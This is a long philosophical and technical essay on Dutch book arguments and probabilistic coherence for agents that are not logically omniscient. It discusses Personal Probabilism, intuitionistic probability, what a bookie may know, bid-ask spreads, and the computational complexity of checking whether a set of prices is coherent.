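If impossible worlds can be open for agents, Personal Probabilism might seem to forbid nothing. Dogramaci raised this worry about a similar theory by the philosopher Robbie Williams, which counts only the worlds that might be actual for the person concerned. Suppose somebody thinks there is a one-half chance of rain tomorrow, a one-half chance of snow, and a three-quarters chance of one or the other. If rain and snow exclude each other, these numbers break the addition rule. But an interpreter can always avoid calling her irrational by saying that, for her, it might both rain and snow. Dogramaci holds that we should never call people irrational if we could instead credit them with an extra possibility, with no other drawback. Since any sentence might be false for somebody, he concludes that the theory requires nothing of anyone.

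Pettigrew takes the worry to apply to his own norm. He replies that even if every sentence can be rationally doubted by someone, it doesn't follow that any one person can rationally doubt them all. He has taught logic for years and has proved many times that "if *p* then *q*" implies "if not *q* then not *p*", so he has ruled out every world in which this is false and ought to be certain of it. He could still break the norm, because ruling out worlds and setting degrees of confidence are separate processes. If he were only 50% confident one day despite having ruled out those worlds, he would be irrational.

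This reply is convincing when there is evidence, besides people's betting prices, of which worlds they have ruled out. Examples are a student's completed truth table and a computer's log of the contradictions it has found. The researcher Abram Demski uses such a log to define a "relative" form of coherence. When someone's bets are the only evidence, Dogramaci's appeal to a charitable interpreter is harder to answer.

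### Where to draw the line

Eells thought that Hacking's axioms did forbid something but were "much too weak". In Hacking's version of the Dutch book argument, the bookie knows no more than the agent, so if the agent hasn't noticed that its prices are incoherent, the bookie hasn't either. According to Eells, this amounts to requiring only that people not know they are incoherent.

Personal Probabilism is stricter than that. An agent open to the three-trade book above violates it whether or not anybody has noticed the book. But it remains lenient towards agents that have barely thought about their sentences. In one of Pettigrew's examples, an agent prices A, B and C without noticing that C is the sentence "A or B". It has eight worlds open and may price C below A. (Pettigrew adds that one can still criticise an agent for skipping reasoning that would have been worth its cost.)

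Eells also objected to Daniel Garber's alternative. Garber treats some sentences as atoms, ignores their internal structure, and requires certainty only about truths that hold because of how "and", "or", "not" and "if" combine the atoms. Two sentences must then have the same price whenever a truth table over the atoms shows them to be equivalent, even if the table has a billion rows. Yet the agent may doubt "For all *x*, if *x* is F then *x* is F", because this sentence counts as an atom. Eells thought Garber required too much in one respect and too little in another. He wanted the requirement to depend on how complex the logical facts themselves are, or else for rationality to come in degrees according to how complex a fact an agent can miss. He did not try to construct the measure of complexity that either idea needs.

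In *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004), Haim Gaifman describes an agent that works with a finite set of sentences at any one time. A proof counts only if all of its steps belong to that set. If φ and ψ are in the set but the lemmas connecting them are not, their prices may differ. Adding the lemmas makes the proof available, and the prices must then be equal. The requirements on a limited reasoner are therefore definite, but they depend on which sentences it is considering. Pettigrew prefers not to assume that all of a person's reasoning at a given time takes place within some restricted language.

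Dogramaci amends Hacking's solution by replacing what people know with what they are in a position to know, so that they can't escape a requirement by refusing to believe something obvious. He also applies the requirement only to sentences they have considered or ought to have considered. People are in a position to know whatever follows by a simple step, but without a proof they are not in a position to know Fermat's last theorem. On this view, an agent that has considered both φ and "not not φ" should price them equally, since each follows from the other in one step. It is less clear whether the agent should price the two sentences in the pair based on Peirce's law equally, because Dogramaci doesn't define "simple".

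### Prices before a proof

Garrabrant and colleagues object instead that relaxing the constraints on probabilities until the agent has a proof, as Hacking does, leaves open what the probabilities should be in the meantime. Consider an agent that knows a certain digit of π has exactly one of ten values but hasn't computed it. Personal Probabilism requires the agent's ten prices to add up to $1. It allows $0.10 for each digit, but also $0.99 for 9 and a cent shared among the others. Garrabrant and colleagues would distrust a reasoner who was almost sure, for no reason, that a very remote digit was a 9.

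This shows that avoiding a sure loss is only a small part of pricing hard sentences well. It doesn't refute Hacking, since classical coherence is just as permissive about the roll of a die. But an agent that has computed the first million digits has good evidence about the next one, and Personal Probabilism doesn't require it to use that evidence. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) proposes a criterion that is meant to require this, by considering a trader's profits over an unlimited series of days. The criterion still uses something close to Hacking's worlds. Each day, it values the trader's shares by the truth assignments that are consistent, in propositional logic, with what a theorem prover has established so far.

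### Bets that nobody may ever settle

So far, every share has paid according to whether its sentence is true, but real bets pay only when somebody finds out whether it is. Weatherson (2003), in *From Classical to Intuitionistic Probability*, considers bets on who committed a disputed murder. It may be sensible to offer less than 50 cents for each of "he did it" and "he didn't", even if a winning bet comes with interest for the delay, because there is a good chance that nobody will ever know and neither bet will pay.

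In the usual Dutch book against these prices, the bookie buys both shares from the agent for less than $1 together and collects $1 on one of them. If the question stays open, the bookie collects nothing and the agent keeps the money. Weatherson, following Gilbert Harman, therefore thinks that calling such prices incoherent begs the question.

Weatherson keeps the structure of probability theory but changes the underlying logic. He requires that logical falsehoods have probability 0, logical truths have probability 1, A is no more probable than B if A entails B, and the probabilities of A and B have the same sum as those of "A or B" and "A and B". These conditions give ordinary probability if the logic is classical. In intuitionistic logic, "φ or not φ" is not in general a logical truth, so the probabilities of φ and "not φ" can add up to less than 1. Weatherson argues that, if bets pay only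 once their outcomes become known, the prices that avoid his kind of Dutch book are exactly those that satisfy the intuitionistic version of the conditions.

In intuitionistic logic, φ entails "not not φ", but the reverse does not hold. Proving "not not φ" means showing that nobody could refute φ, which may fall short of proving φ. If φ is a mathematical conjecture and both shares pay only on an intuitionistic proof, the ten-cent book can end in four ways.

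| What mathematicians eventually prove | Share in φ pays | Share in "not not φ" pays | Agent's net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ | $1 | $1 | −$0.10 |
| "Not not φ", but never φ | $0 | $1 | +$0.90 |
| "Not φ" | $0 | $0 | −$0.10 |
| None of these | $0 | $0 | −$0.10 |

The agent can win 90 cents, so its prices of $0.50 and $0.60 no longer guarantee a loss. If it had priced φ at $0.60 and "not not φ" at $0.50, the bookie would reverse the trades, and the agent would lose ten cents in three of these outcomes and $1.10 in the other. Weatherson uses the same reversed prices to show that pricing equivalent sentences equally isn't enough. He assigns weights to four stages of knowledge, and one of the weights is negative. φ is known only at a stage with a weight of 0.6, so its price is $0.60. "Not not φ" is known at that stage and at an earlier one with a weight of −0.1, so its price is $0.50. The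 resulting prices are equal for all intuitionistically equivalent sentences and satisfy every other condition, but they make φ more probable than "not not φ", which it entails.

The remaining requirement, that φ cost no more than "not not φ", also applied to the agent who had learned only half of the equivalence. But Weatherson assumes that everyone in the market is good at logic, so his theory does not help an agent that has overlooked a proof. "Not φ" and "not not not φ" are equivalent even in intuitionistic logic, and pricing them differently still leads to a sure loss. Different prices for φ and "not not φ" also lead to a sure loss if the question is certain to be settled. For example, everyone will know by the end of May whether the bridge has opened, and enough computing will reveal any digit of π.

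The result also depends on which proofs count. Most mathematicians accept classical proofs, and a classical proof of "not not φ" becomes a proof of φ with one more step. If shares pay on classical proofs, those in φ and "not not φ" always pay together, and the ten-cent loss is certain again. A share in "φ or not φ", however, pays at once even if neither half ever does. Demski points out that the bookie can then guarantee a profit if the two halves together cost more than the whole, but not if they cost less. He adds that ordinary coherent prices remain safe under either kind of proof, so unsettled bets remove a reason to require classical coherence but give no reason to abandon it.

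Changing the terms of a bet can also change which prices are safe. Dietz (2010), in *On Generalizing Kolmogorov*, makes this point about supervaluationist logic. In that logic, a statement about a borderline case, such as "This reddish patch is red", can lack a truth value. If a bet on such a statement pays nothing, the Dutch book argument supports pricing a sentence at the probability that it is true. If the bookie cancels the bet instead, the argument supports pricing the sentence at the probability that it is true given that it has a truth value. A similar cancellation clause would weaken the agent's defence of its ten-cent gap. If the contract refunds both trades unless somebody proves φ or "not φ" by a deadline, the agent loses ten cents when somebody does and breaks even otherwise, with no chance of winning the 90 cents.

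## What the bookie may know and which bets the agent must accept

If a stable hand tells a bookie which horse is lame and the bookie wins money as a result, nobody concludes that the losing bettors were irrational. Abram Demski argues from such cases that a Dutch book argument is convincing only if the bookie knows no more than the agent. A sure loss has to occur however things might turn out, and only someone with the tip can be sure of a loss that depends on it.

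### Is an unproved theorem inside information?

Demski thinks the rule becomes unclear when the bookie's advantage is a calculation. Suppose an agent has measured the two shorter sides of a right-angled triangle at 20 and 21 metres, and prices "The longest side is 29 metres" at $0.30. A bookie who works out that 20² + 21² = 29² can buy a share for 30 cents and collect a dollar. One could call this a Dutch book, because the agent's own measurements imply the answer, or one could object that the bookie had done a calculation the agent hadn't, which is an advantage much like the stable hand's tip.

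The ten-cent book seems different at first, because the bookie makes the same two trades whether or not the bridge opens, and so doesn't need to know whether it will. By contrast, an agent might face three boxes, one of which holds a prize, and price a share in each at a third of a dollar, where a share pays a dollar if its box holds the prize. Someone who has looked inside can buy a share in the right box and gain 67 cents. But no fixed set of trades at those prices loses the agent money wherever the prize is, so a bookie has to know where it is to be sure of a profit.

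However, the bookie must know that the two sentences are equivalent. For an agent that considers all four worlds possible, the two trades amount to a bet on whether the sentences differ in truth value. A bookie who has seen the proof already knows the result, just as the person who looked in the boxes knows where the prize is.

Mahtani, in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, describes two advantages that a bookie must not have. The first is knowledge of the outcome. Betty will pay 50 pence for a bet that returns a pound if a fair coin has landed heads, so a bookie who knew how the coin had landed could offer her the bet only after tails and always win. The second is foresight about the agent's opinions. A cricket fan thinks at breakfast that a match has a one-half chance of being cancelled, and raises this to three-quarters by lunchtime because storm clouds have gathered. A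 bookie who foresaw the change could buy a one-pound bet on cancellation from the fan at 50 pence and sell it back at 75, yet the fan has done nothing wrong. By the same reasoning, a bookie who buys a share in φ for $0.50, produces a proof of φ and sells the share back for $1 has shown only that they read the proof before the agent did.

The classical argument makes no such allowance for logic. As Garrabrant and colleagues note, citing Eells, de Finetti's bookie needs to know only one logical fact that the agent doesn't. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the consequences of an agent's beliefs to a tree that outgrows any container, so someone who has explored branches the agent hasn't can always make a Dutch book against it. Two limited reasoners who had explored different branches could therefore each make a Dutch book against the other.

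Defining "sure loss" more carefully does not easily settle the matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if a sure loss is one that can be foreseen, an agent can violate the probability axioms without facing one, and it is unclear whether the agent or someone else must be able to foresee it. If a sure loss is one that a mechanical test can detect, even the axiom that logical truths have probability 1 is too strong, because no such test exists for logical truth in general.

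In a discussion with Demski, someone raised the extreme case of a bookie who knows the agent's computational limits and offers only bets that those limits will make it lose. They thought the same problem arose with ordinary facts, and that an agent that kept losing could infer that the bookie knew more and stop betting. Demski agreed. He thinks dropping a bookie after a run of losses differs from avoiding one from the start only because, in the second case, the agent already knew what the losses would have taught it. The classical theory assumes that the agent knows all of logic from the start. Demski doesn't object to this for an agent with enough computing power, but he thinks any other agent should avoid easily computed Dutch books and accept that it may fall for harder ones.

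### A bookie who sees only logical form

Mahtani limits the bookie's knowledge in another way. In the usual picture, as she describes it, the bookie reads a spreadsheet of the agent's degrees of confidence in every claim the agent has an opinion about, and knows nothing else about the world. She thinks even this is too much knowledge. Her example is Charlotte, who is 75% confident that London is a capital city but only 80% confident that she is 75% confident of it. The bookie sees the 75%, pays Charlotte 80 pence for a bet that her confidence is 75%, and collects a pound. Charlotte is certain to lose 20 pence, although Mahtani doesn't think coherent people must know their own degrees of confidence exactly.

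She therefore hides the meanings of the non-logical words from the bookie. The bookie understands "all", "not" and the other logical terms, and can see each sentence's structure. But for all the bookie knows, "All whales are mammals" means that all fish are pencils. An agent is incoherent only if some set of bets that it considers fair would lose money under every interpretation of the non-logical words. Charlotte does not count as incoherent, because "confidence" might mean half of what it usually does. The claim about her confidence would then be false, and she would keep the 80 pence. Alan does count as incoherent, because he is 60% confident that all whales are mammals and 50% confident that not all of them are. He pays £1.10 for two bets that return exactly £1 between them, whatever "whales" and "mammals" mean.

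This bookie can also use the ten-cent book, because the two negations in "not not φ" are visible to them. The person who priced the sentences about Stokely Carmichael and Kwame Ture differently is safe from this bookie, since the two names might refer to different people.

Pust, in *Dutch Books and Logical Form*, replies that rationality requires more than a bookie could check from logical form. He thinks a rational person must be certain that nothing is red and green all over, and that if Ann is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Carl, then Ann is taller than Carl. The same problem arises when an agent sets different prices for sentences that must have the same truth value, such as "Ann is taller than Bob" and "Bob is shorter than Ann". A bookie who doesn't know what "taller" and "shorter" mean can't tell that these sentences must agree, so an agent could price them at $0.50 and $0.60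 and still be coherent in Mahtani's sense.

Other examples of Pust's, such as "If someone knows that P, then P", become logical truths if one adds a logic of knowledge to ordinary logic. He doesn't think this strategy works for his examples about heights and colours. He also rejects requiring certainty about all necessary truths, because a rational person may doubt that water is H₂O. In his view, Dutch books reveal failures that one could discover without information about the world outside one's own opinions. This standard doesn't excuse an agent that has missed a difficult proof, since one can in principle discover any theorem that way.

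His second objection is that Charlotte may not be safe. If logic can include a logic of knowledge, it can presumably include a logic of confidence, with its own symbols for "my", "now" and "confidence in". The bookie would then see a formula, La, with 75% beside it, and a second formula meaning "My confidence in La is now 75%" with 80% beside it. Even without knowing what La means, the bookie can see that the same formula appears in both places and take the 20 pence as before. Mahtani thus needs a narrow logic to protect Charlotte, but narrowing the logic permits more unreasonable price gaps.

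Mahtani's account does not limit how long the bookie may spend looking for bets. If two sentences have the same truth value under every interpretation, then an agent who sells a bet on one and buys the same bet on the other at a higher price loses money under every interpretation. The agent is therefore incoherent even if the shortest proof of the equivalence is extremely long.

Mahtani's bookie knows the meanings of fewer words than the classical bookie but has just as much computing power. Hiding the meanings excuses some price gaps between sentences that are equivalent only relative to arithmetic, because "digit" and "π" are not logical words. But the bookie can put the axioms of arithmetic into the sentence. A short, finite list of axioms is enough to prove any correct calculation with whole numbers, including the calculation of a digit of π. Let α (alpha) be the conjunction of these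 axioms. If the 87,653rd digit is a 7, then a suitably written version of "If α, then the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7" is true under every interpretation, so the agent must price it at $1.

### Coherence with the contradictions found so far

Demski defines *relative coherence* for an agent with a program that searches a given set of sentences for a contradiction within a given time limit. The program returns 1 if it finds one in time and 0 if it doesn't. The agent logs the results, and the bookie knows only as much logic as the log contains. Prices are coherent relative to the log if they meet three conditions.

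1. Every price is between $0 and $1.
2. If the program has found a contradiction in "not φ" alone, the price of φ is $1.
3. If the program has found a contradiction between φ and ψ, the price of "φ or ψ" is the sum of their prices.

These are the usual axioms of probability, with "found to be contradictory" in place of "logically impossible". Four log entries are enough to force equal prices for φ and ψ.

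| The program has found a contradiction in | So the prices must satisfy |
|---|---|
| ψ and "not ψ" together | ψ + "not ψ" = "ψ or not ψ" |
| "not (ψ or not ψ)" alone | "ψ or not ψ" = $1 |
| φ and "not ψ" together | φ + "not ψ" = "φ or not ψ" |
| "not (φ or not ψ)" alone | "φ or not ψ" = $1 |

The first two rows imply that "not ψ" costs $1 minus the price of ψ. The last two imply that it costs $1 minus the price of φ, so φ and ψ have the same price. The first two contradictions are trivial to find. The third shows that φ implies ψ and the fourth that ψ implies φ, and finding either might take any amount of work. Until the program finds the fourth, the agent may price φ at $0.50 and ψ at $0.60, as long as it prices "not ψ" at $0.40 and "φ or not ψ" at $0.90.

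This makes the idea of an equally ignorant bookie precise, but it is very lenient towards an agent that has done no work. If the agent has never run the program, the log is empty and any prices between $0 and $1 are allowed.

Demski did not settle when prices that meet the three conditions exist. Some imaginable logs allow no such prices, since the program might report a contradiction both in φ alone and in "not φ" alone. He expected that a real proof system would not produce such logs. He also asked whether the conditions rule out every Dutch book. He was uneasy that they use only contradictions in one or two sentences, while the program can search larger sets.

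These three conditions are not enough. Suppose, for example, that the program has found that A, B and C cannot all be true, and has found nothing else. An agent that prices each of them at $0.70 meets all three conditions. A bookie who has read the log can sell it all three shares for $2.10, knowing that at most two will pay. Personal Probabilism prevents this if the personally possible worlds are the truth assignments that the log hasn't excluded. In each of those worlds at most two of the three sentences are true, so their prices can't add up to more than $2.

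Demski also wanted to constrain how prices change as the log grows. Suppose the agent prices φ at $0.50 and thinks there is a 20% chance that tomorrow's search will refute it, which would reduce the price to zero. If the search finds nothing, the price should rise to $0.625, because 0.2 × $0 + 0.8 × $0.625 = $0.50. In general, today's price should be the average of the prices the agent would set after each possible result, weighted by how likely it thinks each result is.

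To support this rule with a Dutch book, Demski had to let the bookie observe the program's results and settle bets on them, although he had first assumed that the bookie was as ignorant as the agent. He admitted that his only justification was that the argument needed this step and that the resulting requirement still seemed possible to satisfy. An agent that hasn't noticed that "A and B" is equivalent to "B and A" might also set different prices for φ conditional on each, so Demski derived the averaging rule only for cases in which the log already contains the contradictions needed to show that exactly one of the possible results will occur. He didn't establish whether any system of prices can satisfy the three conditions and also change in the required way.

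### Refusing to bet

So far the agent has traded whenever the bookie asked, and has valued a set of bets at the sum of their separate prices. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) calls this way of valuing a set of bets the *Package Principle*.

An agent can avoid any Dutch book by refusing to bet. Some defenders of the argument therefore begin with forced betting, in which the agent must post prices and an opponent chooses the size and direction of each trade. Even then, according to the encyclopedia, a price gap may cost the agent nothing. The philosophers Kennedy and Chihara pointed out in 1979 that the opponent may need to know a very complicated logical truth to make the book. Forced betting can also reward a guess. Suppose the agent knows that a sentence is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, but not which. At a price of $0.50 it is certain to lose to an opponent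 who knows the answer, while at $1 or $0 it might lose nothing, even though 50% may be the most reasonable degree of confidence.

The opponent might even trade in the wrong direction. If the agent buys φ for $0.50 and sells "not not φ" for $0.60, it gains ten cents for certain. Alan Hájek calls this a "Czech Book" and observes that it seems to support violating the axioms just as strongly as a Dutch book supports obeying them. He solves this by assuming that agents accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. An agent that prices both sentences at $0.50 would then buy φ for $0.45 and sell "not not φ" for $0.55, also gaining ten cents for certain. Any agent can therefore make a sure gain, but only one with a price gap will accept the sure loss.

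In *Coherence*, Skyrms treats the bookie as a dramatic device, so refusing the trades doesn't answer him. An agent that turns down both trades keeps its ten cents but still has two opinions about one thing. *Dutch Books and Decision Theory* replies differently, arguing that people can decline wagers but not decisions. On this view, every decision is a forced choice among sets of wagers from an imaginary bookie. A commuter who has to choose a house in April, for instance, is in effect betting on whether the bridge will open in May. This weakens refusal as a defence but doesn't restore the sure loss. For that, the commuter would also have to face a second decision that matched the other half of the ten-cent book, and there is no particular reason to expect one in ordinary life.

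Schwarz gives reasons for an agent to decline a bet at its own price. It may already have bet heavily that it will buy nothing more today. It may also care about the net outcome of all its transactions, and then it is unclear why it should make every trade in a Dutch book just because each looks fair by itself. Considering the net outcome, like following Rabinowicz's advice to consider a whole series of offers together, helps only an agent that already knows the sentences are equivalent.

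The delay before bets pay out weakens some Dutch books. Darrell Rowbottom noted in 2007 that selling a bet can be worth more to an agent than buying it at the same price, because the seller has the money in the meantime. But the agent in the ten-cent book receives $0.50 and pays $0.60 on the first day, and the later payments cancel out, so it is ten cents poorer immediately, however long the bridge takes.

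### Suspecting the other side

The agent can consider why somebody is making an offer instead of refusing every one. Suppose it gives φ a probability of 0.5. It thinks that one in five of the people who approach it know whether φ is true and trade only on the winning side, while the others buy or sell at random. If φ is true, the probability that the next person wants to buy is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If φ is false, that probability is 0.4. An offer to buy therefore raises the probability of φ to 0.6, and an offer to sell lowers it to 0.4, so the agent should sell bets on φ at $0.60 and buy them at $0.40.

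The same calculation for "not not φ", starting from a probability of 0.6, gives a selling price of about $0.69 and a buying price of $0.50. A bookie who tries the ten-cent book must now pay $0.60 for φ and receives only $0.50 for "not not φ", so the agent gains ten cents. The agent was suspicious of people who know whether φ is true, but its suspicion also protects it against a bookie who knows only that the sentences are equivalent.

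Inside information is harder to guard against in mathematics than in horse racing. A racecourse can ban stable staff from betting, but a mathematician can't easily promise to know no more theorems than the agent does. But an agent that suspects everybody will turn down many trades that would have been good for it.

### Records and standard forms

The agent could keep a record of its positions and check each new offer against it. As with the swaps of contracts, this protects an inattentive agent but not an unaware one, which can read the entry for φ without seeing any connection to "not not φ". The record may still help the unaware agent once the shares have paid out, because it can then see that the two sentences had the same truth value and that the pair cost it ten cents. After a few dozen such pairs, it might notice what they have in common.

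Alternatively, the agent could rewrite every sentence in a standard form before setting a price. If it deletes double negations and puts the parts of each "and" sentence in alphabetical order, then φ and "not not φ" become the same string of symbols and get the same price, as do "A and B" and "B and A".

The Peirce's law pair needs more rules. Rewriting "if A then B" as "not A, or B" and simplifying the negations turns (*p* → *q*) → *p* into "*p* and not *q*, or *p*". To reduce this to *p*, the agent also needs the rule that "A and B, or A" is equivalent to A. A complete truth table would be a standard form for all sentences of this type, if the agent had time to fill it in. Once sentences can contain "all" and "some", no program can compute a standard form that works for every equivalence, because comparing the standard forms of two sentences would then always show whether they were equivalent,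 and no mechanical procedure can do that.

### Quoting a spread

A spread protects the agent without requiring it to recognise any equivalence. Let *p* and *q* again be the prices of two equivalent sentences, with *q* the higher, and suppose the agent adds a half-spread *h* when it sells and subtracts *h* when it buys. It now sells the cheaper share for *p* + *h* and buys the dearer one for *q* − *h*, so its loss on the pair is

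(*q* − *h*) − (*p* + *h*) = (*q* − *p*) − 2*h*.

The bookie makes no profit if *h* is at least half the price gap, so a half-spread of five cents was enough to block the ten-cent book. Books with more trades are easier to block, because the bookie pays the half-spread on each trade. The three-trade book guaranteed a profit of five cents against an agent that strongly suspected an equivalence, and a half-spread of two cents would remove that profit.

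The "reluctance to bother with trifles" that Ramsey mentioned doesn't protect an agent the way the spread does. If the agent minds only the nuisance of placing a bet, the bookie can trade a thousand shares at once, which makes the bet worth the nuisance. The spread applies to every share, so larger trades don't overcome it.

Choosing *h* is difficult. An agent that knew the size of its price gap would know that the sentences were equivalent and could close the gap. Otherwise it has to guess how large its gaps might be. The $0.90 gap between "1 + 1 = 2" and a true sentence about an uncomputed digit of π, for example, requires a half-spread of $0.45. If the agent used that half-spread for every sentence, it would refuse to pay more than $0.55 for a dollar it was certain to receive. A half-spread of $0.50 covers every possible gap, but if the agent gives a sentence even odds, it will never sell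 that sentence for less than $1 or pay anything to buy it.

### An unlimited supply of new pairs

One might reply that the agent loses little money by pricing two equivalent sentences differently. The bookie takes ten cents, somebody explains the equivalence, and the agent prices the two sentences equally from then on. If it also limits how many shares it will trade at once, each pair of sentences can cost it money only once.

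The bookie can always make a new pair of equivalent sentences by putting two more negations in front of φ, or by adding "and (χ or not χ)" to it, where χ is any sentence. If the agent remembers only the pairs on which it has lost money, and values the two sentences in each new pair ten cents apart, it loses $100 on the first thousand pairs and another $100 on the next thousand.

The bookie doesn't have to be a better mathematician than the agent to do this. The bookie can start from φ and make a hundred small changes that each preserve its truth value, and so know that the final sentence is equivalent to φ. The agent sees only the first and last sentences, and may find it much harder to work out the steps between them.

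To stop these losses, the agent has to learn patterns of equivalence. Once it has learned that two negations cancel, it can set equal prices for φ and any sentence that puts an even number of negations in front of φ. It will need a different pattern for sentences that add "and (χ or not χ)" to φ, and more patterns for any other kinds of equivalence the bookie tries.

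## How hard it is to find that two sentences are equivalent

A bookie who builds a long sentence from φ step by step needs almost no extra work to know that the two are equivalent, but anyone else has to work it out. The difficulty depends on what the language can express and on who chose the sentences.

### P, NP and coNP

A truth table can settle any equivalence that depends only on "and", "or", "not" and "if", but it may be too long to fill in.

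| Letters | Rows in the truth table | Time at a billion rows a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | About a microsecond |
| 40 | About 1.1 trillion | About 18 minutes |
| 100 | About 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> | About 40 trillion years |

Cleverer programs can often handle far more letters than truth tables can. Computer scientists therefore ask how fast the running time of the best possible program grows with the length of its input. They generally count polynomial growth, such as growth with the square or cube of the length, as feasible, and exponential growth as intractable (Fortnow, Kilian and colleagues, *Betting Boolean-Style*, 2003).

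The class *P* contains the yes-or-no problems that some program solves in polynomial time. *NP* contains those in which every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time. An example is satisfiability, the problem of whether a formula is true in at least one row of its truth table. Finding such a row may take a long time, but checking one is quick. *coNP* contains the problems in which every "no" has such a proof. Equivalence is in *coNP* because a single row in which two sentences differ proves that they are not equivalent. A "yes" has no obvious short proof, since it depends on all the rows.

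Equivalence is also *coNP-complete*, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in coNP. A formula is equivalent to the contradiction "A and not A" exactly when it is true in no row of its truth table, so a fast test for equivalence would also settle satisfiability. Every problem in NP reduces to satisfiability, so P and NP would be the same class. Fortnow and colleagues report that most computer scientists believe P and NP differ, and intractability results usually depend on that assumption.

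These complexity classes describe the worst case, so most pairs of sentences might still be easy. They also don't measure how hard any single pair is. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, points out that a problem with only one input has no interesting complexity, because the best program for it just prints the right answer. An equivalence is therefore hard only for a method that must also handle many other pairs.

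### Arithmetic

No program can decide, for every pair of arithmetic sentences, whether the two are equivalent. A program can go through all possible proofs in order of length, and this search will eventually find every equivalence that has a proof. But if it hasn't found a proof that two particular sentences are equivalent after checking a billion proofs, the agent can't tell whether it ever will.

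No program can produce coherent prices for all the sentences of arithmetic. Suppose one did, and for simplicity suppose every price was in whole cents. We could then write a second program, D, that computes the first program's price for the sentence "D prints 1" and prints 0 if that price is above 50 cents and 1 otherwise. A standard trick lets D refer to its own text in this way.

If a program finishes, the axioms of arithmetic can prove what it prints. So if the agent's price for "D prints 1" is above 50 cents, arithmetic refutes the sentence, and the price should have been zero. If the price is 50 cents or less, arithmetic proves the sentence, and the price should have been $1. Either way, the price is wrong by at least 50 cents. A bookie who knows the agent's pricing program can find this mistake with little more computation than it takes to run that program.

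The argument uses only two requirements of coherence: provable sentences must cost $1 and refutable ones must cost nothing. A program that decided equivalence could meet both by pricing every sentence equivalent to "1 + 1 = 2" at $1 and every other sentence at zero. Since the argument shows that no program can meet both, no program can decide equivalence either.

### Checking a whole list of prices

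Prices can be incoherent even if no two sentences are equivalent. *Probabilistic Satisfiability* (Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou, 1988) begins with an example from Nils Nilsson. If A has probability 0.8 and B has probability 0.3, can "if A then B" have probability 0.6?

There are four possible worlds, with weight *w*₁ for the one where A and B are both true, *w*₂ where only A is true, *w*₃ where only B is true, and *w*₄ where neither is true. The three probabilities are coherent if some nonnegative weights satisfy four equations.

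- All weights: *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *w*₃ + *w*₄ = 1
- A: *w*₁ + *w*₂ = 0.8
- B: *w*₁ + *w*₃ = 0.3
- "If A then B": *w*₁ + *w*₃ + *w*₄ = 0.6

Subtracting the last equation from the first gives *w*₂ = 0.4, so *w*₁ = 0.4 and *w*₃ = −0.1. A weight can't be negative, so the answer to Nilsson's question is no.

Linear equations whose unknowns must not be negative form a *linear program*, which software can solve quickly relative to its size. But the program here grows exponentially, because *n* letters give 2<sup>*n*</sup> worlds, each with an unknown weight.

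Georgakopoulos and colleagues proved that checking a list of prices for coherence is NP-complete. The problem is at least as hard as satisfiability, because pricing several sentences at $1 each is coherent only if some world makes them all true. It remains NP-complete even when each sentence contains at most two letters, each possibly negated, joined by "or", although satisfiability is easy for such sentences.

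Their proof uses the problem of colouring a network with three colours, which one can restate as a problem about timetables. Suppose a school has three days for exams and must put exams that share a student on different days. An agent knows this rule and knows that no exam takes place on two days. For each exam, it prices "Monday", "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" at a third of a dollar each. If a timetable exists, moving every exam forward one day (and Wednesday's exams to Monday) gives a second timetable, and doing so again gives a third. Giving each timetable a weight of one third produces the agent's prices, so the prices are coherent. Conversely, if the prices are coherent, every world with positive weight puts each exam on exactly one day, so it is a timetable. Although the prices look sensible, checking that they are coherent therefore means finding out whether a timetable exists.

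Some restrictions make the problem easy. Georgakopoulos and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for checking the prices when each sentence contains at most two letters and the connections between letters never form a loop.

### Where the bookie's stakes come from

If no suitable weights exist, a second linear program, called the *dual*, has a solution, and that solution is a Dutch book. The dual's unknowns are a sum of money, *k*, and the numbers of shares the bookie sells to the agent, with negative numbers for shares the bookie buys. The shares must pay the agent at most *k* in every world, but cost the agent more than *k* at its own prices.

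With Nilsson's numbers, the bookie can sell the agent one share in A and one in "if A then B", and buy one share in B from the agent. The agent pays a net $0.80 + $0.60 − $0.30 = $1.10 for this package, which never pays more than $1.

| World | The package pays the agent | Agent's net result |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | $1 + $1 − $1 = $1 | −$0.10 |
| Only A | $1 + $0 − $0 = $1 | −$0.10 |
| Only B | $0 + $1 − $1 = $0 | −$1.10 |
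| Neither | $0 + $1 − $0 = $1 | −$0.10 |

A Dutch book may need more trades than this. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (Finger, 2019) gives an example in which a doctor believes that every patient with a certain disease has at least two of three genes, but finds each gene in only 60% of patients. An agent with these opinions prices each gene at $0.60 and each of "gene 1 or 2", "gene 1 or 3" and "gene 2 or 3" at $1. If a bookie buys a share in each gene and sells a share in each "or" sentence, the agent loses at least 20 cents. Any five of the six prices are coherent, so the bookie needs all six trades.

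The dual has few unknowns but one condition for every world. Georgakopoulos and colleagues avoid listing all these conditions. Their method proposes some stakes, searches for a world whose condition they violate, uses that world to correct them, and repeats. Finger describes a method for the original program, which starts with a few worlds, tries to fit weights to them, and searches for another world that would improve the fit. In both methods, calculating the weights or stakes is easy, but searching for a suitable world is NP-hard.

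### Proving coherence and proving a sure loss

Georgakopoulos and colleagues also showed that whenever prices are coherent, there is a short proof that they are. If any weights fit the prices of *m* sentences, then some weights fit them using at most *m* + 1 worlds. To prove that the prices of 100 sentences about 100 letters are coherent, someone therefore needs to list at most 101 worlds and their weights. Anyone can check the list by evaluating each sentence in each world and adding up the weights of the worlds where it is true.

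A Dutch book is just as short to write down, since it needs only one stake per sentence, but it is hard to check that the agent loses money in every world. *Arbitrage Opportunities Correspond to Probability Inequality Identities* (Doty, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that confirming a guaranteed profit on logical bets is equivalent to bounding the solution to a *MaxSAT* problem, which is the largest number of sentences in a given list that can be true together. Checking such a bound is coNP-hard.

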